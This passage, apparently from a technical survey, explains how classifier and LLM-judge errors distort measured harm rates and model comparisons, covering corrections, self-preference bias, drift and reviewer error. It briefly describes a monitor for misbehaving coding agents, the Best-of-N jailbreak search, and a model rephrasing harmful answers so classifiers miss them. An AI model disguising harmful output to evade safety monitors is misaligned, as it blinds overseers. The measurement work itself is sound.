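The posts sent to human reviewers come from the same weighted sample. This matters because the measured rate is a share of views, so the error rates must be too. Suppose 1% of posts are very popular and receive 10% of all views, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless popular posts but only 0.05% of other harmless posts. Counted by views, the false positive rate is about 0.145%. A validation sample that treated every post equally would give a rate of about 0.06%, and a correction based on that figure would leave more than half of the false positives in the measured rate.

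Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the language model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. For the three policy areas, that change is typically 5% to 6.5% of the average rate.

The one-tenth rule makes sense given Greiner's result, since correcting for a very small f may add more noise than it removes bias. At the threshold, about one flag in ten is false. If the classifier also misses one violation in ten, the two errors cancel and the raw rate is right. But if it misses half of all violations, the raw rate is 44% too low. The false positive rate doesn't measure missed violations, so only the comparison with human labels can reveal this error.

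Even showing that f is below the threshold requires a large sample. If the measured rate is 0.1%, the threshold is 0.01%. To be 95% confident that f is lower than that, reviewers would have to check a simple random sample of about 30,000 non-violating posts and find no false positives.

When the measured rate jumps unexpectedly, the system labels the same posts again, and policy experts review the flagged posts that contributed most to the rise. If the classifier caused the jump, Pinterest re-estimates the classifier's error rates and uses them to recalculate the rate for the affected days. Correcting only later days could create another jump in the series even if what users saw had not changed.

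## When the classifier errs differently on the systems compared

When researchers compare two models, false positives cancel only if the classifier makes each kind of error equally often on both. Suppose instead that it has a false positive rate of f_A on model A's answers and f_B on model B's, and that J differs in the same way. Each flagged rate is still f + Jθ, so the measured difference is

p_B − p_A = (f_B − f_A) + J_Bθ_B − J_Aθ_A

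If the error rates are equal, this reduces to J times the true difference. If they aren't, almost anything can happen. In the rare-harm example, the classifier flags 0.190% of the old model's answers, although only 0.1% are harmful. The table shows five possible successors, with sensitivity unchanged at 90%:

| New model's true rate | False positive rate | Flagged rate | True change (points) | Measured change (points) | Result |
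|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.100% | 0.145% | −0.050 | −0.045 | Shrunk |
| 0.05% | 0.145% | 0.190% | −0.050 | 0 | Hidden |
| 0.05% | 0.200% | 0.245% | −0.050 | +0.055 | Reversed |
| 0.05% | 0.050% | 0.095% | −0.050 | −0.095 | Inflated |
| 0.10% | 0.050% | 0.140% | 0 | −0.050 | Invented |

A rise in the classifier's false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.145% hides a true halving of harm. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect this rise, because accuracy falls only from 99.89% to 99.85%. Collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because spurious differences then look more statistically significant. With a million answers from each model, the spurious improvement in the last row would be nearly nine standard errors from zero.

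Sensitivity would have to change far more than the false positive rate to mislead as badly. With the true rate fixed at 0.1%, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 45% would lower the flagged rate by 0.045 percentage points, which would look like a halving of harm. On a test set where most answers are harmful, sensitivity matters more than the false positive rate.

### Equal accuracy is not enough

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this algebra to attack success rates. An attack is an attempt to make a model comply with a harmful request, and the measured success rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

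These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other. J is 0.60 on both, and neither accuracy nor J reveals the difference in error rates. The difference between the two false positive rates accounts for the whole 14-point gap.

The paper also cites a study in which two judges ranked two models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge measured an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge measured 64% and 36%. Unless chance explains the reversal, at least one judge must have had different error rates on the two models, because equal error rates can't reverse a difference when J is positive.

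### Unusual answers and long ones

Some models respond in ways that a classifier tends to mislabel. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often labeled harmful. This error was rare with other models, so Claude 2.1 would have looked less safe than it was.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem is general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy changed with the model that wrote the answers. However, people labelled only answers that another classifier had already flagged, so the audit provides little evidence about how the judges treat ordinary harmless answers.

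Answer length can have a similar effect. In one benchmark study, measured attack success fell as models wrote longer answers. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues consider it plausible that the judge's error rates depend on length. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that language-model judges used to prefer longer answers regardless of content. Newer models show less of this bias, and some now penalise padding, but the improvement is uneven across model families. Changing the judge could therefore change the measured gap between a terse model and a wordy one.

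### Judges that grade their relatives

Many developers grade a model with another model from the same family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured whether this affects yes-or-no verdicts. Twelve models wrote answers and judged one another's work on criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a test. The study counted how often each judge wrongly passed a failed answer, which is equivalent to a harm classifier missing harmful content.

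As a judge on a programming benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right. Part of the reason could be that a strong model fails only on hard problems, where mistakes are difficult to spot. But when problems were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and two of the other judges showed no preference for their own work. The effect was much weaker on an instruction-following test, where it was statistically significant for only two judges.

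The team also examined HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, using a majority vote of five models as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.0, so using GPT-5 to compare the two would add 2.6 points to its own lead. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, overrated itself by 10.9 points and underrated GPT-5 by 12.5, which would shift a comparison between them by 23 points in its own favour. The two Llama models did not favour themselves. In the instruction-following test, a majority vote of several judges reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

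*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found a similar pattern in a safety test. A Gemini 2.5 Flash judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, while a GPT-4o judge rated 18% safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers safe. The check covered 150 answers. The percentages would fit 50 answers per model, in which case the judges' totals for Gemini 3 Pro differ by four answers.

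Other experiments cast doubt on whether judges favour related models because they are related. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not influence the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection higher when told it was their own and lower when told it was another model's, whether or not this was true. Removing names from the material a judge sees is therefore an easy precaution.

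*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on planted faults. The judges seemed to favour their own model families, but the pattern vanished once the analysis accounted for the type of fault. Judges can still bias a comparison without favouring their own family. If a judge tends to miss wrong medication doses, a system that makes mostly dosing errors will look safer than an equally dangerous system that makes other errors.

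Comparing figures from two different judges is even riskier. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, the Grok and Gemini judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while the ChatGPT judge did the opposite. If two developers each publish a violation rate from their own judge, part of the difference may come from the judges' different errors.

### Auditing the comparison

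Researchers usually validate a classifier with one overall figure, which reveals little about how well the classifier measures a difference between systems. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) illustrates the problem. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompts, some of which pressed the model to give a definite answer. An automated pipeline then labelled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the pipeline scored 0.916 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Yet its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. With only 48 answers per prompt, chance could account for this spread (p = 0.11).

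A second audit put reference labels on the same 300 pairs of model and question under several prompts. In the pipeline's labels, telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. In the reference labels, the rise was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 7.8). Another difference shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0, and a third barely changed, from −16.3 to −16.7. No one could have predicted from the overall F1 score which of the three differences would stay about the same under the reference labels.

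Crayton also tried correcting the 11.3-point difference using separate error rates for each prompt. This gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The interval is wide because 48 answers per prompt are too few to estimate the error rates well. Labelling the same cases under both prompts was far more informative. However, the reference labels came from another language model, so the audit shows that two automated labellers disagree more under some prompts than others, but not which of them is right.

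In pipelines like this one, where simple rules label the clear cases and a language model labels the ambiguous ones, errors can also differ between systems because some systems give more ambiguous answers than others. Suppose the rules make no errors on balance and the language model adds two false alarms per 100 answers it labels. If 20% of one system's answers and 50% of another's are ambiguous, their flagged rates will be too high by 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points. This makes the second system look worse by 0.6 points, even though the rules and the language model each have the same error rates on both systems.

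### Why shared error rates magnify the mismatch

The Rogan–Gladen correction can remove the distortion if researchers know the classifier's error rates on each model. Estimating these rates separately doubles the hand-labelling, so researchers may want to measure them on an existing model and reuse them for its successor. Lee and colleagues showed that reuse works if the classifier's verdict depends only on whether the answer is truly positive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* investigates what happens when the verdict also depends on which model wrote the answer.

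With shared values of f and J, the corrected rates are (p_A − f)/J and (p_B − f)/J. Subtracting one from the other removes f:

corrected difference = (p_B − p_A) / J

Dividing by J restores a true difference that label errors have shrunk. But the observed difference p_B − p_A also includes a false difference created by unequal error rates, and the division enlarges that too. If J is 0.5, a false difference of 5 points becomes 10 points.

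The paper also derives the bias in a single corrected rate. If researchers correct model A's rate with error rates measured on model B, the result is wrong by

[θ_A(q_A − q_B) + (1 − θ_A)(f_A − f_B)] / J_B

Label errors multiply the true differences between systems by J, so any method that shares error rates across systems and recovers those differences from the flagged rates alone has to divide by J. The paper shows that prediction-powered inference, for example, becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction if researchers reuse one model's labels for another.

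In the paper's simulations, two models differ in true accuracy by five percentage points, and "positive" means a correct answer. In one series, the judge's overall quality varies, but J is always 0.05 higher for the second model. The raw difference is biased throughout, though only slightly when J is high. The shared correction becomes more biased as J falls, and its confidence intervals contain the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J. Separate corrections avoid much of this bias but become very noisy. Prediction-powered inference, using hand labels for each model's answers, gives intervals with close to the intended 95% coverage.

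In the other series, J is 0.3 for the first model and rises from 0.3 to 0.6 for the second. When the second model's J reaches 0.6, the shared correction has more bias and worse coverage than no correction. Suppose the true accuracies are 70% and 75%, and the judge is right about 65% of the first model's answers and 80% of the second's, for correct and incorrect answers alike. The measured accuracies are then 56% and 65%, a gap of 9 points instead of 5. Dividing the measured gap by the first model's J of 0.3 gives 30 points.

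### A reversal on real data

The paper then tests the methods on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. These results concern accuracy and not safety. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. A third of the questions served as the validation sample. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points:

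| | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |
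| Prediction-powered inference, twice the labels | −0.7 | −0.4 | +14.2 | +13.3 |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but 74.6% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The raw verdicts therefore overstated Qwen's accuracy and understated Gemma's, which reversed the ranking. The shared correction used Qwen's error rates, as a developer would if it had already labelled answers from an older model. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, a large difference in the wrong direction. The 95% confidence interval, −49 to −19, excludes zero.

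Using separate error rates avoided that mistake, but the interval ran from −64 to +53. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right with the same number of hand labels as the shared correction. But its estimate of +14.9 was too high, and its interval, 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true value of 4.8. Because J is so low for Gemma, the method gives the judge's labels little weight and relies mainly on the hand-labelled questions, where Gemma's lead was probably larger by chance.

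In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead with both judges. The paper therefore treats J and its difference between models as warning signs, and says that an interval containing zero does not make it safe to use shared error rates.

The two error rates also need to be checked separately, because J can stay about the same when they change in opposite directions. In an additional test on engineering questions, the interval for the difference in J again included zero, but Mistral Large's false positive rate was 36% for Gemma and 20% for Qwen, a statistically significant difference. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but the raw verdicts gave an estimate of 9.3 and the shared correction gave 20.8.

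A measured difference can also be correct by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large estimated the two systems' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when they were really 33% and 31%. The measured gap was 2.5 points and the true gap was 2.6, because two very large errors happened to cancel.

### Checking each model's flags

Rare-harm classifiers usually have a much higher J than these judges, so dividing by it does little damage. The danger is a difference in false positive rates between the systems, which a shared correction does not remove. When a false positive rate of 0.145% on one system offsets a halving of harm, the two flagged rates are equal, so their difference is zero and remains zero after division by 0.899.

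Detecting the change in the false positive rate directly, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about 95,000 hand-labelled harmless answers from each model. Reviewing flagged answers again takes far less labelling, because 47% of the old model's flags are genuine, compared with 24% of the new model's. Multiplying each flagged rate by its precision gives harm rates of 0.090% and 0.045%, showing the halving. With 200 reviewed flags from each model, the estimated ratio of the new harm rate to the old would be about 0.5, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.37 to 0.67.

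This works only if the classifier has the same sensitivity for both models, which flagged answers alone can't show.

### When errors are related to the outcome

The same problem arises when a label is the explanatory variable. The attenuation factor κ applies only if misclassified cases have the same average outcome as correctly classified ones of the same true status. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives the exact formula without this assumption. If b is the true difference in the outcome, then

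measured difference = κb + w₁(caught − missed) + w₀(false positives − true negatives)

The brackets contain differences between average outcomes. The weights are

w₁ = precision × miss rate + (1 − negative predictive value) × sensitivity

w₀ = (1 − precision) × (1 − f) + negative predictive value × f

In the rare-harm example, w₁ is about 5% and w₀ about 53%, so the estimate depends heavily on what the false positives are like. The return rate for borderline conversations is 10 points higher than for other harmless ones, which adds 5.3 points to the measured difference and raises it from 9.5 to nearly 15.

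Farahat's own data show the opposite case, in which missed positives cause the problem. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as fully remote or not. Farahat then estimated the pay premium for remote jobs by comparing postings for similar kinds of work. Employers had marked 4,787 postings as remote. The model missed 55% of these but flagged only about 1% of the others, and most of those were remote according to their text. A researcher who checked only flagged postings would have found a precision of about 95% and not looked for missed ones.

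The model tended to miss remote jobs when a long posting mentioned remote work once, and caught those whose short postings announced it at the top. Long postings were usually for better-paid jobs, so among comparable remote jobs, the missed ones paid about 8% more than the caught ones. The misses therefore lowered average pay in the flagged group and raised it in the unflagged group.

The model's labels gave a pay premium for remote jobs of 0.086 log points, or about 9%. A correction based on 650 hand-checked postings raised the estimate to about 0.14, or 15%, so the original was nearly 40% too low. The employers' own markings gave 0.150. Dividing the original estimate by κ would have raised it only to about 0.12, because the error counts imply a κ of about 0.74 within groups of similar jobs.

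Farahat tested which errors were responsible by altering the labels and repeating the analysis, treating the employers' markings as the truth. Removing every false positive left the estimate at 0.077, while removing every miss raised it to 0.153. When the same number of postings were missed at random, the estimate was 0.128. About two thirds of the bias therefore came from which postings the model missed, and most of the rest came from how many it missed.

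The LinkedIn data also measure the length effect directly. Among comparable remote jobs, the model missed 45% of the shortest fifth of postings and 63% of the longest fifth. If a harm classifier behaved like this and a new chatbot gave longer answers, the classifier's sensitivity could fall from 55% to 37%. With few false positives, the flagged rate would drop by about a third without any change in harm.

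These figures come from one dataset and one small model. Misses do not always matter more than false positives. Farahat calculates that if 3% of cases are positive, the classifier misses half of them and the errors are random, misses must outnumber false positives by about 33 to 1 before they cause half of the bias. If outcomes are higher in the missed cases than in the caught ones by half the true effect, a ratio of 1.4 to 1 is enough. The rare-harm example has only one miss for every ten false positives, so false positives would usually cause most of the bias there.

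Researchers have to read some unflagged cases to tell which situation they are in. In the LinkedIn study, an initial sample of 350 postings was enough because about one in 13 unflagged postings was remote. A rare harm would require a far larger sample.

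## When the mix of cases changes

A classifier's error rates can change from month to month even when researchers use it to track a single model. Sensitivity is an average over easy and hard harmful cases, so it depends on what share of them are hard. OpenAI's coding-agent monitor, for example, caught 97.6% of severe cases and 69% of borderline ones. Its sensitivity would be about 83% if half of all misbehaviour were severe and the rest borderline, but about 72% if only a tenth were severe, even though the monitor would label each transcript the same way.

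The false positive rate is an average over harmless cases. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers on sensitive subjects and 0.01% of all other harmless answers. If sensitive subjects make up 5% of harmless traffic, the false positive rate is about 0.06%. If a news event doubles their share, the false positive rate rises to about 0.11%. If the true rate of harmful answers stays at 0.1% and sensitivity stays at 90%, the flagged rate rises by a third, from 0.15% to 0.20%.

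*PromptOps* (2026) calls this problem judge drift: a fixed judge agrees less with people over time because the cases it sees have changed.

### The spectrum effect

Doctors have known about the problem for decades and call it the spectrum effect. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many tests had proved worthless after a promising start. One reason was that researchers had tested them on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which made the tests look more accurate than they were.

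Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test most often misclassifies people close to its cut-off, so its error rates depend on how many such people there are. In their hypothetical example, researchers evaluate a test for bacterial infection on infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and on controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in this group, but 72% and 92% in the general population, where 10% of people are infected. A doctor who relied on the hospital figures would think a positive result meant a 78% chance of infection, when the chance is 50%.

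Using the hospital figures in a Rogan–Gladen correction would also give the wrong prevalence. The test flags 14.4% of the general population, and correcting that with 97% sensitivity and specificity gives 12.1% instead of the true 10%. A developer makes the same mistake by validating a harm classifier on blatant violations and innocuous small talk, then using those error rates to correct a figure from live traffic.

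*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested safety judges only on answers that another judge had already flagged. They did little better than chance, although they had agreed closely with people in earlier studies. The spectrum effect may also explain this difference, because testing only flagged answers excludes most of the easy refusals. High accuracy on ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on these harder cases.

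Even among the harder cases, the judge's accuracy varied with the type of harm and the attack. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps an answer that the judge labels harmful. This search can find harmless answers that the judge mislabels as well as harmful ones. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

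### What has to stay the same

To follow a trend without labelling new cases by hand, researchers have to assume that something about the classifier's output has stayed the same. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, distinguish two assumptions:

- **Stable error rates:** harmful outputs get the same range of scores as before, and so do harmless outputs. Only the share of harmful outputs changes. The Rogan–Gladen correction works under this assumption.
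- **Stable calibration:** a score means the same as before, so 20% of outputs that score 0.2 are still harmful. The number of outputs with each score may change. The average calibrated score gives the true rate under this assumption.

The choice matters in the three-score example, where the true rate is 4.1%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged only the 200 outputs that scored 0.8.

Suppose the true rate halves to 2.05% because fewer users ask for harmful help, while the scores within each class stay the same. The flagged rate falls from 2% to 1.21%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (1.21% − 0.42%) / 0.386 = 2.05%, the true rate. The average score falls only to 3.35%, as in the earlier comparison of two models.

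### When label errors exaggerate progress

Suppose instead that a mitigation turns every blatant case, with a score of 0.8, into a borderline one, with a score of 0.2. Of these 200 outputs, 160 used to be harmful, and now 40 are. The true rate falls from 4.1% to 2.9%, and the average score gives the right answer. But no output now scores above the threshold, so the harm rate from hard labels drops to zero. The Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts false positives that no longer occur and gives a rate of −1.1%.

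The table compares this mitigation with three other changes:

| | True rate | Flagged rate | Corrected rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.1% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Half as much harm, same scores within each class | 2.05% | 1.2% | 2.05% | 3.35% |
| Half of the blatant cases become borderline | 3.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| All blatant cases become borderline | 2.9% | 0% | −1.1% | 2.9% |
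| Blatant cases only look borderline | 4.1% | 0% | −1.1% | 2.9% |

Here label errors make a 29% reduction in harmful outputs look like a 100% reduction, whereas regression dilution makes progress look smaller than it is. The mitigation worked only on the harmful outputs that the classifier could detect and left the other 250. This could easily happen in practice, because a developer who uses a classifier to find harmful outputs will tend to fix the kinds it flags.

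Researchers can tell that something is wrong when the corrected rate is negative, but a wrong rate can also look plausible. If the mitigation affects only half of the blatant cases, the corrected rate is 1.5%, although the true rate is 3.5%. Harm has fallen by 15%, but the raw rate has fallen by 50% and the corrected rate by 63%, so the correction has made the error worse.

In the last row, the model has learned to phrase its harmful answers less bluntly. The answers are as harmful as before, but the classifier scores them 0.2. Neither assumption holds, and every automated estimate falsely shows an improvement.

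### Choosing an assumption

Wu and Resnick simulated the consequences of choosing the wrong assumption. When they assumed stable error rates, they estimated the rate of positive cases by finding the mix of positive and negative cases that best reproduced the new scores. This extends the logic of the Rogan–Gladen correction to whole score distributions. When they assumed stable calibration, they averaged the calibrated scores.

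| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True rate | Estimate assuming stable error rates | Estimate assuming stable calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Error rates | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Calibration | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Calibration | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

In the second row, the true rate rose from 20% to 60%, but the weak classifier's calibrated scores barely moved. In the last row, a rise from 31% to 33% looked like a rise to 98%. A method that assumes stable error rates enlarges any change in the scores, because a weak classifier with stable error rates would show only a fraction of the real change. A wrong assumption causes less error when the classifier is strong.

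Wu and Resnick suggest deciding which assumption is more plausible by asking what causes what. A disease causes its symptoms, so sick people may have much the same symptoms whether the disease is rare or common, which favours stable error rates. But a comment's words cause readers to find it toxic, which favours stable calibration. Labels for harmful chatbot answers resemble the toxicity case, since reviewers judge the text.

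Calibration can change even when reviewers and the classifier judge each text as they did before, because the mix of texts can change. Suppose half of the outputs that score 0.2 are fiction, none of it harmful, and the other half are vague instructions, of which 40% are harmful. If users stop asking for fiction, the share of harmful outputs at this score will rise from 20% to 40%.

Wu and Resnick also used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022. They calibrated it on about 1,150 hand-labelled comments from each of three platforms. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit if they assumed stable error rates, but more toxic if they assumed stable calibration. Sampling error was much smaller than the gap between the two estimates, so a confidence interval based on either assumption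 alone would have been misleadingly narrow.

### How to test a trend

The most reliable test is to label a fresh validation sample in each period. Reviewers can draw it evenly from across the range of scores, so that it includes more harmful cases than a random sample would. In the three-score example, they could label 200 of the outputs that score 0.2. About 20% would be harmful if the mitigation had made the answers safer, and about 32% if it had only made them less blunt, with a standard error of about three percentage points.

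Researchers can't calculate error rates directly from such a sample. They first have to weight each score by its share of real traffic. If reviewers labelled 200 outputs at each of the three original scores, they would find about 202 harmful ones, 160 of them with the top score. Without the weighting, the sensitivity would appear to be 79% instead of 39%.

If researchers know what is changing in the mix, they can estimate error rates separately for each type of case. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long answers, correcting each group's rate and then averaging. For the classifier that makes more errors on sensitive subjects, using separate false positive rates for those subjects and for everything else would remove the effect of the news event. This works only if error rates within each group stay the same and each group has enough labels of its own.

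Stored scores make it easier to check whether the old error rates still apply. If they do, the Rogan–Gladen correction should give the same estimate of the true rate at any threshold. When the true rate halves in the three-score example, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1 both give 2.05%. When half of the blatant cases become borderline, the two thresholds give 1.5% and 4.1%. A difference larger than sampling error would show that the error rates have changed.

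A similar check on the scores alone cannot disprove stable calibration, because any set of scores could be calibrated. Wu and Resnick suggest applying two independent classifiers instead. If both give similar rates under one assumption but not the other, the first assumption is more plausible.

Researchers can also watch for any change in the distribution of scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares recent scores with a reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. It detected 86.8% of artificial changes. However, the reference prompts were benign and most of the new ones were harmful, so an alarm could simply mean that more prompts were harmful. Leong therefore describes the result as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. False alarms were 5.4 times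 as common on varied, realistic traffic unless the monitor was recalibrated on it.

### New kinds of harm

A developer who tracks only the number of blocked outputs won't notice harm that the classifier misses, because missed harm doesn't change that number. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added ten categories of harmful content, one at a time, to traffic checked by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The miss rate ranged from 10.5% to 40.9% depending on the category, while the rate of wrongly blocked material was at most 7%. GPT-5 Nano supplied the reference labels.

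Sandoval and Topcu instead trained a small model to estimate from Llama Guard's internal state how likely each verdict was to be wrong. A monitor based on these estimates detected all ten categories. But the new material typically made up 11.5% of traffic by the time the alarm went off, which is far too late for harms that occur a few times per 100,000 answers.

After an alarm, the system labels new cases and updates the small model. In 79 of 100 trials, this restored the earlier standard within a fixed labelling budget. In the other 21, the developer would have had to retrain Llama Guard itself.

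### Updates to the classifier

A classifier update can also change a trend. Wu and Resnick noticed that in May 2022 Perspective API began giving many comments much lower scores. Without calibration, the estimated toxicity of all three platforms dropped at once. Wu and Resnick had kept their labelled comments, so they could run the new version on them and see how the meaning of its scores had changed.

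*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this kind of check into a continuous test. The current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled cases. Since those cases never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li tried this on ratings of chatbot answers and summaries, switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. With 200 fixed cases and frequent re-scoring, the test detected the switch in all 60 runs on the chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 cases and less frequent re-scoring, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

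Li also tested a common alternative, which checks for a statistically significant change at the 5% level after every new observation. Among the runs on the chatbot answers, it raised a false alarm in 75% of those where nothing had changed, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Li's method limits the risk of ever raising one, however often researchers check.

A fixed set cannot reveal a change in the mix of cases, because its mix never changes. In the mitigation example, the classifier would pass this test perfectly even though its results indicated that harm had disappeared. Small sets are also poor at detecting the small changes in error rates that matter for rare harms. If the false positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.145%, enough to hide a halving of harm in the rare-harm example, fewer than one verdict in 200 would be expected to change.

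Newer judges aren't reliably better or stricter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another, and only one step gave a robust gain in accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three judges on the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient, and the evidence for a shift in the Gemma judge was inconclusive. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each one.

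No recalibration could recover the distinctions that the Mistral judge had stopped making. The same version still distinguished good from bad code in a separate test, so a check on one task may miss a failure on another. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on the intended task before using it, and estimate that about 200 calls are enough to tell a simple shift in scores from a more serious failure.

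Some safety classifiers take as input another model's embeddings, the numbers that model uses to represent text internally. Updating that model can disrupt the classifier even if the classifier itself stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by adding noise to the embeddings. Before the noise was added, a toxicity classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one at least 85% of the time. Afterward it did so about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, so a developer who monitored confidence could easily have missed the failure.

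The simulated updates may have been much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe the noise as turning each embedding by about 1 degree, but random noise of the stated size in each of 896 dimensions would turn it by about 30 degrees. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and recommend retraining the classifier after every model update and checking it against newly labelled cases.

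## When the reference labels are wrong or errors are shared

The corrections described so far measure a classifier's errors against reference labels, which they assume are correct. But reviewers also make mistakes, and those mistakes carry over into the corrected rate.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful and the classifier labels every one of the 10,000 correctly. The reviewers who supply the reference labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

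| | Reviewers say harmful | Reviewers say harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Classifier passes | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags only 90 of the 189 answers that the reviewers call harmful, so its sensitivity appears to be 48%. Its false positive rate appears to be 10 in 9,811, or 0.1%. With these figures, the Rogan–Gladen correction changes the flagged rate from 1%, which was correct, to 1.89%, which is exactly the reviewers' rate of 189 in 10,000.

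The same thing happens with any classifier. If r is the share of answers that the reviewers call harmful, and q′ and f′ are the classifier's apparent error rates against them, then the flagged rate is

p = q′r + f′(1 − r)

Solving this for the unknown rate gives r, however good or bad the classifier is. A classifier that copied the reviewers perfectly, including their mistakes, would have an apparent sensitivity of 100% and would also give a rate of 1.89%.

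The correction can be even less accurate if the validation sample has a different mix of cases. On a test set where half the answers are harmful, the perfect classifier would appear to have a 9% false positive rate, because the same reviewers would wrongly pass many harmful answers that it flags. Correcting the live rate with figures from that test set would give −9%.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes a partial remedy that Greenberg and Jekel proposed in 1969. Researchers measure the false positive rate where positives are rare and the sensitivity where they are common, so that few of the reviewers' mistakes affect either figure. In the example, taking the false positive rate from live traffic and the sensitivity from the half-harmful test set gives a corrected rate of 0.91%. However, this remedy requires harmful answers in the test set to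 be as easy to detect as those in traffic, which the spectrum effect makes doubtful.

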